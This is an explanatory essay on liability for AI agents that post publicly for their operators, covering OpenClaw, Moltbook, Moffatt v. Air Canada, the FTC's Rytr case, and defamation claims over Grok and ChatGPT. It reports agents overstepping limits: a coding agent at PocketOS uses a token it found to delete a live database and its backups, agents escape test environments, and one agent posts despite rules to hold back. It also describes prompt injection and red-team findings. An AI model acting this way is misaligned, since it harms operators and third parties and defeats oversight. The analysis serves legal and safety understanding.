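# AI agents that speak publicly for their operators, and who answers for what they say

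## How an AI agent comes to speak in public for someone

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting or replying, with little or no human approval of each one. People and organisations use agents to run accounts on public platforms, where they answer questions, comment on other people's posts and publish their own. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and that it speaks for. The developer is the company or group that made the model or the agent software, and the platform is the service where the agent posts, such as X, Reddit or GitHub.

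The practice spread after November 2025, when OpenClaw appeared. This open-source program runs on a user's own machine and connects a language model to messaging apps, files and the web. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents similar to Reddit, followed early in 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) reported 2.6 million registered agents there in its first weeks. A few months later, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) reported just over 200,000 with a verified human behind them, so the number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many people were involved.

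Most uses are routine. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a busy business owner who gives an agent some product material and asks for two weeks of posts across seven platforms. The discussion below uses an invented case of similar scale, a small charity that runs a food bank. Its only paid employee, the director, has no time for social media, so she sets up an agent to manage the charity's account.

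### One cycle, from wake-up to published reply

A scheduler inside the agent program starts each cycle automatically, every 30 minutes by default in OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, this wake-up is now an ordinary automation job that the operator can edit, whereas older versions relied on a checklist in a file. The job that comes with a new installation sends its results privately to the owner. To get public replies, the director connects the charity's account and writes her own job telling the agent to check the mentions and answer them.

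When the agent wakes at 9:00, the model retains nothing from the 8:30 run, so the program rebuilds the situation from text files. The persona file sets out who the agent is and how it should behave. Others hold working rules, notes about the owner and long-term memory. On every turn, the program places these in the model's context, the text the model works from. OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives default limits of 12,000 characters for each file and 60,000 in total. The program cuts off text beyond these limits, and a rule in that text has no effect unless the model later opens the full file. The food bank's persona file is short: be warm, be quick, stick up for the people we serve. Its memory file includes a note that the Mill Lane bakery gives bread on Fridays.

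Next the agent requests the account's new mentions from the platform, and the program adds them to the same context. In one of them, a man asks, "Didn't the Mill Lane bakery get caught selling the bread it was meant to give you?"

The model generates a response piece by piece, including a request to use the publishing tool to post the reply "Sadly yes, and we have ended the partnership." Both statements are false. The program carries out the request with the access key that the director stored, and the platform shows the reply under the charity's name and logo. The agent then saves a note of what it did. If that note mentions the end of the partnership, the false claim will appear among the charity's own facts at 9:30.

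Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. In every session the agent answered comments on its own posts, fetched the 25 newest posts, chose three to comment on, upvoted and followed others, and sometimes wrote a post. The researchers varied the persona file, the model and the working rules separately. The persona file affected style most: average length ranged from 9 words under one persona to 261 under another, compared with 92 for the default. An agent with a contrarian persona used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. The exact numbers deserve little weight because there was only one agent per setting, and the study measured style, not truth or harm. Still, a page of text from the operator seems to strongly influence how an account comes across.

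OpenClaw agents can edit their own files, so the operator may not be the only author of the persona file. Wilson and colleagues withheld permission to change it, hoping to prevent the kind of drift they associate with the agent that attacked a maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library.

### How a stranger's post can steer the agent

The man's question about the bakery entered the same context as the director's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to make safe. A well-built database keeps commands and data apart, so nothing a visitor types into a form can run as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the operator's words and a stranger's.

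Someone could therefore reply to the food bank that automated assistants on this account must announce a closure until Monday, and the agent might post the announcement. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The bakery reply is a milder case that involved no attacker. It came from a leading question and instructions in the persona file to be warm and quick.

Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email and chat accounts. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed libellous claims to one another. They also refused some requests, including one to help fake an email's sender. The participants were looking for failures, so the study shows that such failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often they do.

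Platforms can put text into the context too. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how an agent with the Moltbook add-on fetches a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows the instructions in it. Moltbook can change the behaviour of many agents by editing that file, without their operators doing anything.

David C doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection and recommends limiting the damage. He passes on the rule that an agent handling text from some person should have no more privileges than that person has. The rule is sensible for an agent that sorts email but awkward for the food bank. A stranger has no right to publish in the charity's name, so an agent that reads strangers' mentions would lose the publishing tool it exists to use. The remaining options are to have a person, or a filter that doesn't depend on the model, check each draft before it is published,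 or to accept the risk.

### Three degrees of delegation

How much the director knows about a given post depends on what she has handed over.

She might have the agent write drafts and publish only those she approves. She then knows the exact words of every post, and she would probably have caught the bakery reply. But she won't always know where a claim came from, and after forty harmless drafts about opening hours, she may only skim the next one.

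OpenClaw's default rules lean towards this arrangement, since they list emails, tweets and public posts among the things the agent should ask about first. But those rules are only text in a file, and OpenClaw describes the safety guardrails in its prompt as advisory. For hard enforcement, it points operators to approvals and tool policies, which the program itself applies. If the director wants to see every draft, she needs a setting that blocks the publishing tool until she approves the post.

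Standing permission is one approval, given in advance, that covers many later actions. The director might allow the agent to answer questions about opening hours, what to donate and where to bring it. She knows what kind of reply the agent should send under that permission, but she hasn't read each one and may not know it exists. The bakery reply falls outside the permission, and she finds out about it from the log, if she reads it, or from the baker.

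With an open-ended instruction, such as "raise our profile and stand up for our guests", the agent also chooses the subjects, the tone and the people it mentions. The director knows nothing about any particular post except the goal she set. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. That goal leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must report back and whether it can pass work to other agents. The food bank's instruction likewise leaves open, for instance, whether the agent may criticise a donor or take sides in a council vote.

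An agent's written rules are an unreliable guide to how independently it behaves. In the Moltbook experiment, one agent was instructed to stay out of any discussion when uncertain, yet it posted in eleven communities, more than any of the other twelve agents. Nobody approved its posts, because "limited autonomy" in that experiment meant that the model was supposed to check itself. Shapira and colleagues saw roughly the opposite in early 2026. Their agents kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act alone, though faulty scheduling may partly explain this.

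An operator can also use different degrees for different statements. The director could require drafts for anything that names a person or business and give standing permission for the rest. A charity of this size should probably do that.

### Who is involved, and what each can see

The bakery reply involves five parties, and none of them has the full picture.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
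|---|---|---|
| Operator (the charity) | Its instructions, the memory files, and the log of posts if someone reads it | The persona file, permissions, access key and off switch |
| Developer (the model company and the makers of the agent software) | The model company may see text that passes through its servers; the software's makers may see nothing | Training, default files, built-in limits |
| Platform | The post, the account and its activity, but not normally the persona file | Access, labels, removal, suspension |
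| Reader | The post, the account's name and any label | Whether to believe, report or answer it; an answer may enter the agent's next context |
| Person spoken about (the baker) | The post, once somebody points it out | Almost nothing beforehand; afterwards, a complaint or a lawsuit |

The charity has the most control, but a director who reads the whole log can see what the agent posted and still learn very little about why. Kolt doubts that monitoring, the usual remedy when someone knows less than the party acting for them, will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

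### Who is at fault, and who must put it right

The baker wants to know who did this to him, and he wants a correction and perhaps money. People tend to treat these as one question, but whoever caused the harm may not be the one who can correct it or has to pay for it. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's crash without having done anything wrong, and a platform can take down a post it had no part in writing.

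In law, a principal is the one on whose behalf another acts, here the charity. Actual authority is power that the principal has in fact given. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects an agent's settings and permission toggles to be evidence of actual authority, and suggests that a user might also imply authority by repeatedly letting the agent do something without stepping in. If the director had watched the agent gossip about donors for months, her silence could count against the charity.

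Apparent authority is power that outsiders reasonably believe an agent has because of what the principal said or did. The food bank put its name and logo on the account, so a reader can reasonably believe that it has dropped the bakery, whatever the agent's private instructions were.

Vicarious liability is being liable for someone else's wrong without being at fault, as an employer can be for an employee's. Negligence is a failure to take the reasonable care one owes someone, causing harm.

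Commentators disagree about how well the rules on authority fit software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and a program is not a person. Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against than apply it to software directly. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks American courts will probably still ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did.

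The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) gives a more definite, though non-binding, answer for that jurisdiction. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable. The charity could still be vicariously liable for its director if she set the agent up negligently.

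On defamation, the Taskforce would treat anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication as a publisher. Reviewing the output beforehand makes a person more likely to count as one, but so does deliberately deploying AI to make public statements in the course of one's business. The director would therefore gain little by not reading her drafts, and she would lose her best chance of catching the error.

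Developers can also be liable for a post, though they are less directly involved in it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the Taskforce's view that makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. However, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises the position as more liability for the developer the more the system can do without human input.

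Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

The degree of delegation probably matters most for negligence. If the director approved the bakery reply, the issue is whether she checked it with reasonable care. If she gave standing permission, the issue is what limits she set and how often she looked at the log. If she gave an open-ended instruction, the baker's lawyer would ask whether a careful charity would have let the agent act so freely.

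### Two kinds of disclosure

An account can disclose that a machine is speaking without disclosing whom the machine speaks for, and vice versa. The food bank's account shows the charity's name, but readers may well assume that a volunteer writes the posts. If an account is labeled "automated" but doesn't name its owner, readers know that it is a bot but have nobody to complain to. Meta's Muse agent, which writes as a seller on Facebook Marketplace, raises both issues.

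A reader who knows that a machine wrote the bakery reply might wonder whether anyone at the charity had checked it. The baker can ring the director if they know the machine speaks for the food bank. But a name on a profile doesn't prove who runs the agent, since a prankster could run one under the food bank's logo. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority.

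An account can honestly disclose that it is automated and whom it speaks for without showing how much its operator has delegated to it. The label "Automated account of the food bank" fits both an agent whose every reply the director approves and one she last checked in March. OpenClaw's default persona file includes the line "You're not the user's voice", which the model receives but readers of the account never see.

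## Air Canada's chatbot and the rule that a company answers for its software

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own chatbot came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812.02 because the airline's chatbot had given wrong advice about a fare. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024), breaks little new legal ground and is of interest mainly for the defence the airline tried.

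### What the chatbot told the passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are lower prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

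The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's policy page, which contradicted the chatbot. According to that page, the airline would not consider requests made after the trip was over.

Moffatt booked the flight out for C$794.98 and, five days later, the flight back for C$845.38. An Air Canada representative had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The representative said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

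### Negligent misrepresentation, element by element

Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The claimant has to prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities.

The first element is that the speaker owed the listener a duty of care. Rivers found that Air Canada owed this duty because of the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading. The second element is that the statement was untrue or misleading, which the policy page and the representative's email readily showed.

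Next, the speaker must have been negligent. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he gave this only a few sentences. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. It did not explain why customers should trust the policy page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. It also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Rivers therefore never had to decide how much testing or monitoring would have been enough, which is what an operator would most like to know.

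The fourth element is reasonable reliance. The link to the correct policy could have weakened Moffatt's case, since one click would have exposed the error. Rivers still thought the reliance was reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one section of a company's site is accurate and another is not.

Last comes loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and awarded the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price. He put this at C$650.88 and added C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (His arithmetic contains two ten-dollar slips, both at Moffatt's expense. The fares and taxes he lists give C$670.88.)

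Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but it did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was what he called a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he described the argument as "a remarkable submission". The airline's own argument was broader and stranger, since it would also apply to what a company's human staff tell customers.

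He rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on that website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He treated the chatbot as a place where the company publishes information, and did not ask whether a program can be an agent in the legal sense. That question comes up again with Meta's Muse agent and its messages to buyers.

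The airline also argued in its defence that its tariff (the contract terms for its flights) excluded liability. It described those terms but did not produce them, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence. A company that submitted its contract might do better, and the ruling leaves open how far a disclaimer can protect a company.

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts. The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would refuse, and it decided this case from written submissions, with an employee representing the airline. A better-prepared defendant could have contested the standard of care, the tariff and perhaps whether the passenger relied on the chatbot.

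In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary named after the case, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Even that step may be smaller than it looks, because Moffatt used the chatbot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nothing in the decision identifies the technology behind it. If the reply came from a script, an Air Canada employee may have written the wrong sentence, and the chatbot was much like a web page. A language model, by contrast, composes sentences that nobody at the company has written or seen. Rivers's reasoning would probably still apply to a language model, because it depends on where the information appeared, not on how the software produced it. But the argument about negligence would change, because a company might show that it had tested the model thoroughly, and the customer might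 reply that everyone knows such models make things up.

Air Canada lost because it had been careless, or at least offered no evidence of care. The ruling does not make a company liable for every false sentence its chatbot produces, so the common summary of the case, that a company answers for its software, is also a little too strong.

The other limits come from the facts of the case. A paying customer asked on his own behalf and received a private reply on the company's own site, and most public posts lack at least one of these features. Suppose the food bank's agent tells a man on X that he can collect a parcel on Saturday, and he pays for a taxi and finds the door locked. The charity has sold him nothing, so he would need another basis for its duty of care. Courts sometimes recognise a duty outside sales, where a speaker takes responsibility for advice and can foresee that a particular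 person will rely on it. The account answered the man's own question directly, so his claim is stronger than that of a woman who reads the same reply a week later and makes the same trip. It probably matters less that the reply appeared on X rather than on the charity's website, since the account carries the charity's name and exists to speak for it.

The baker could not use this tort because he didn't rely on the false reply about his bread. Other people believed it, which makes it a matter for defamation law. The suits over Grok and other AI systems are now testing that law.

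### What section 5 covers in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addresses the same problem through public enforcement of section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in business. Andrew Ferguson (2024), its current chair, sets out the three elements of deception in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*: there must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably; and it must be material, meaning that it bears on their choices. The FTC need not prove that any particular consumer was misled.

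Air Canada's chatbot reply would arguably meet all three elements. A grieving traveller would believe it, and it bears directly on whether to buy the ticket. None of the elements depends on how careful the company was, so in this respect section 5 is stricter than the law Rivers applied. Unfairness is a separate charge, for conduct that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

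Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a passenger in Moffatt's position could not sue under it. It also applies to businesses but generally not to genuine charities, so it would cover the bakery but not the food bank.

### Rytr and the maker of the tool

The FTC has already had one dispute over who is responsible when software writes something false for a customer. Rytr sold an AI writing service with more than forty functions, one of which let subscribers paying $29 a month generate unlimited product reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the customer had never supplied, and that Rytr had therefore given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The doctrine dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that sold falsely labelled wool. The Court held the company responsible for supplying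 the means of the fraud, even though the shops knew the labels were false and only shoppers were deceived.

Rytr settled and agreed not to offer the function again. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* reports that the FTC voted 3–2, with both Republican commissioners dissenting.

Ferguson argued that the doctrine had always covered two kinds of supplier. Some sold goods that were deceptive in themselves or had no honest use, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries. Others passed false marketing claims down a chain of sellers, as the organisers of pyramid schemes do. A tool that drafts reviews has obvious honest uses, and the complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr had generated. In his view, the supplier of such a tool is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive.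 He added that people who lie with generative AI should face the same punishment as if they had used "quill and parchment".

In December 2025, with Ferguson now chair, the FTC voted two to none to set aside the Rytr order. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the allegations the complaint lacked, including that Rytr knew or had reason to know what its users would do. The FTC rarely sets aside an order on its own initiative. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* counts only one or two other instances in two decades.

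For agents that post in public, this outcome favours developers and leaves operators exposed. But Ferguson's dissent relied partly on a human check that such agents can lack. He compared Rytr's output to a first draft, which a person could correct before copying it to a website, whereas an agent with standing permission publishes its draft without review. Its developer would still pass Ferguson's main test, because the agent can also post honest things. However, a developer that hosts the agent and keeps its logs may find it harder to argue that it had no reason to know.

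Developers answer for their own promises in any case. On the day of the Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI service could do. A company that advertised an agent as safe to leave alone with a customer's account could face a similar charge. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC extends the idea to implied promises, saying that a developer that secretly distorts its system's outputs for ideological ends could be deceiving users who expect accuracy.

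### Ferguson's tool view and the FTC inquiry

On 25 September 2026, Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event in Austin and objected to describing AI agents as independent actors. He argued that when a tool has simply carried out an instruction, people would not ask "what do we do about the tool?" Cobun Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson saw such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused.

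He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". An audit trail is a record of what a system did and on whose instructions. The consultant Markus Brinsa reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that Ferguson claimed that when AI companies had described a system as escaping human control, the trail later showed it doing what it had been told. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses now face a de facto federal standard and will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. A conference remark is weak support for that conclusion. Brinsa is more cautious and points out that no rule, statute or court ruling yet supports it.

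Keeping such records is sensible anyway. If the food bank's director saves dated copies of the persona file and the permissions, she can show that she never told the agent to discuss suppliers. But the baker's lawyer could use the same file to show that she told it to be quick and to stick up for the people the charity serves.

The Austin remarks are mostly consistent with his earlier defence of Rytr. In both, the person who uses the tool is responsible for the use. Rytr had only sold software for others to use, while the companies he criticised in 2026 were running AI systems they had made. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set up. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports his suggestion that developers who instruct agents in such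 tests should be liable for the harm if a hack results.

His attitude to the industry has changed more than his legal theory. In 2024 he wanted to give AI companies room, and as late as April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC should not oversee the technology as a whole (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). On 30 September the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The inquiry began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

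The FTC planned to demand documents and compel testimony from executives. Its inquiry included METR, a research group that, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, both companies had used to investigate incidents with their agents. Zweifel-Keegan says the inquiry covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. These accounts don't mention what agents post in public. But if the inquiry leads the FTC to specify what records and limits it expects, it could affect operators who use agents to speak for them.

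### When nobody gave the instruction

If the director tells her agent to post that a rival charity steals donations, she is responsible for the post, as the tool view implies, and the agent's autonomy is irrelevant. The bakery reply is a harder case because she never asked the agent to accuse anyone.

Prompt injection shows the difficulty more clearly. If a stranger's message tricks the agent into announcing that the food bank has closed, Ferguson's remark, taken literally, would make the stranger responsible and not the charity, because the stranger told the tool what to do. The stranger surely deserves blame, but the people who stayed home hungry relied on the charity's name, and the charity chose to let an agent that reads strangers' messages publish under that name.

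An audit trail also would not always show an agent following orders. Brinsa discusses an April 2026 case in which a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and ran into a problem with its credentials. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, and nothing in the system required a person to confirm it. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

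Brinsa's solution is to look at the agent's access as well as its instructions. The agent disobeyed its rules but stayed within the access people had given it. He would ask who set the instructions, who granted the permissions and who made the immediate request, since a different company may have done each. At the food bank, the makers of the agent software wrote the default rules, and the director connected the account and handed over the key.

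This is a better version of the tool view because it still applies when nobody asked for the act. But every agent that posts has a key that somebody gave it, so if giving access were enough for liability, an operator would be liable for every post, however careful she was. Neither Moffatt nor ordinary negligence law goes that far. A more defensible rule would require the director to take care because she gave the agent a key, and hold her liable only if she didn't.

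Even that doesn't help where a statute requires intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI in the week after Ferguson's speech. As Zweifel-Keegan reports it, Ohm agreed that what agents do is not independent of their creators, but argued that the hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks in while pursuing a harmless goal, its operator may not have intended the break-in, and the law does not recognise the agent as having intent of its own. A prosecutor could then have a complete audit trail but nobody to charge. Some defamation claims have a similar problem, because they depend on what the speaker knew or suspected when the false statement was published.

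## Grok's posts on X and the defamation suits over AI statements

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, runs its chatbot Grok as an account on X, the platform it bought in March 2025. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post and get a reply that everyone in the thread can read. No employee approves the replies first. For this account xAI fills three roles that the food bank's case divides among several parties: it built the model, it operates the account and it owns the platform. Nobody has to ask which company was behind a harmful Grok post. The dispute is over whether that company is liable for a sentence that none of its staff had read.

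### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X published antisemitic replies for much of the day. Some praised Adolf Hitler, some linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people, and in several the account used the name "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying.

Four days later xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" from the @grok account itself, writing as "we". According to xAI, an update late on 7 July had reactivated outdated instructions for about 16 hours. These told the model that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reply like a human, keep things engaging, and reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI concluded that these lines had led the model to drop its other rules to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce whatever users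 in a thread had already expressed, including hate speech. The company blamed the code around the account, not the underlying language model. It removed the old code and promised to publish the new instructions.

Only xAI has given that explanation, but it fits what outsiders could see. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after the account repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI attributed those replies to an unauthorised change. In early July, xAI added a line to the published instructions telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line on 8 July.

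The food bank's persona file carries some of the same risk. Its instruction to "be warm, be quick" is much milder than those xAI described, but it also encourages replies that go along with the person asking.

After xAI launched an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, people used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that on 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court prohibited Grok from generating or distributing such images, or child sexual abuse material, in the Netherlands. The court set fines of €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each. It directed its order at the companies that ran the tool and could change it, although a simple version of the tool view would hold the users responsible because they had asked for the images. By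 the time of the ruling, the European Commission had opened an investigation into X over the systemic risks that Grok posed, according to ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026).

Most of the July posts were vile but probably not defamatory. Defamation law covers only false statements of fact about a particular person, and praise for Hitler is not one. Grok's more mundane mistakes carry more legal risk for xAI, as a German campaign group showed in September 2025.

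### The elements of defamation when nobody read the text first

In American law, a person suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused them harm. The details differ between states and countries.

Courts decide whether words state a fact by asking how a reasonable reader would understand them. The writer's private intention doesn't settle the matter, so it makes little difference here that a program has none. A reader would take "Sadly yes, and we have ended the partnership" as an accusation that the baker sold donated bread, whether a person or a program wrote it. Defendants do have one new argument when the writer is a program, which is that everybody knows language models make things up, so no reasonable reader takes their output as fact. Eugene Volokh, a law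 professor, rejects the broad form of this argument on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, because defamation law routinely imposes liability for assertions that come with a clear indication that they may be false. For example, someone who repeats a slander and labels it a rumour can still be liable. The argument would help the food bank even less, because its readers may think a volunteer wrote the reply.

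Publication means that the statement reached at least one person other than its target. This can be hard to prove for a private chatbot conversation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that answers vary between users even when they type similar prompts, so the size of the audience may be unclear. Publication is much easier to prove when an agent posts in public, because its reply has a date, a fixed URL and often a view count.

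Fault is the element that changes most. In the United States, a private individual like the baker normally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a misleading term for publishing a statement knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was true. When the defendant is a newspaper, lawyers ask what the reporter and the editor knew about the sentence. Nobody at the food bank knew about the agent's sentence until it was public, so the baker would have to look for fault in what the food bank did before or after the agent published it.

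Someone can also be at fault earlier, in how they built or set up the system. In a post about negligence on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggests that courts look at which risks a company considered and which alternative designs it investigated. He observes that AI companies studied many possible harms from their models but may not have considered damage to people's reputations. For the director, the comparable failure would be letting the agent reply about named businesses without her approval.

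Later fault means learning about a false statement and leaving it up, or letting the system repeat it. The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* warns against looking only at what a company could monitor in real time, since people would then have no remedy even if the company knew that its tool kept repeating the same accusation. It also argues that knowing models sometimes invent things shouldn't be enough for negligence, because then no company could deploy one. A rule based on notice is a workable middle ground, and it would apply to the food bank's director once the baker has rung her. If she deletes the reply but forgets the note in the memory file, the agent may make the accusation again, and she will find it much harder to argue that she took care.

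Harm is the element of defamation that depends least on who wrote the words. Some American states presume harm from certain accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime, while others require evidence of it. In England and Wales, a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks this would be difficult if only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it.

### Hamburg's order over a Grok post

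Campact is a German campaign organisation that relies on private donations. On 6 August 2025 @grok answered a user with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended on state funding. The reply said that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government, and cited the news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and applied for an interim injunction.

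Hamburg's regional court granted the injunction on 23 September without a hearing, partly because the post was still online (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because Grok's claim was damaging in its context, German law required xAI to substantiate it. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing to support the claim, so the court treated it as untrue.

The judges wrote only three short paragraphs about the fact that software had written the post, which in their view made no difference to whether the statement was lawful. They saw no reason to think that X users discount the account's posts merely because an AI produces them. They thought users would give its statements particular weight, since Grok describes them as based on facts. They held xAI responsible for the statements as the account's operator, because it had at any rate made them its own by presenting them there.

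This last step uses an established German doctrine that a person who visibly takes responsibility for somebody else's content is liable for it as if it were their own. It was enough that xAI ran an account and put the words on it, so the court did not need to decide whether Grok was an agent, an author or a tool. This is close to Rivers's reasoning about Air Canada's website.

The order prohibits xAI from repeating the claim and threatens a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention if xAI doesn't pay. It awards Campact no damages. For operators whose agents post across borders, Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court based its jurisdiction on a German-language post to German users about a German association, rather than on X's availability in Germany.

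The order is a weak precedent because it is interim, very brief and almost uncontested. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, the main proceedings were still pending and only a judgment there could settle the law. When heise's journalists asked Grok about Campact's funding after the order, Grok answered correctly. The order's reasoning would still apply easily to the food bank, which also presents an agent's statements on an account in its own name.

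### Walters v. OpenAI

The leading American judgment concerns a private conversation with a chatbot. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in from the complaint. When he then gave it a link, it first replied that it could not open links, but after further attempts it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of embezzling the foundation's money.

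Riehl was on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. Within about 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false, and he didn't publish it. Walters still sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

She gave three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI's general warnings told users that output might be wrong. Goldman quotes her reasoning at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* and argues that little is left of this kind of litigation if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim.

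Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements", as the ABA Journal reported. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Under the lawyer's theory, OpenAI could not run ChatGPT at all, however careful it was, which she regarded as effectively strict liability. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. She also classed Walters as a public figure, as OpenAI had urged in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), so he had to prove actual malice. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy*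 (2025) quotes her finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false.

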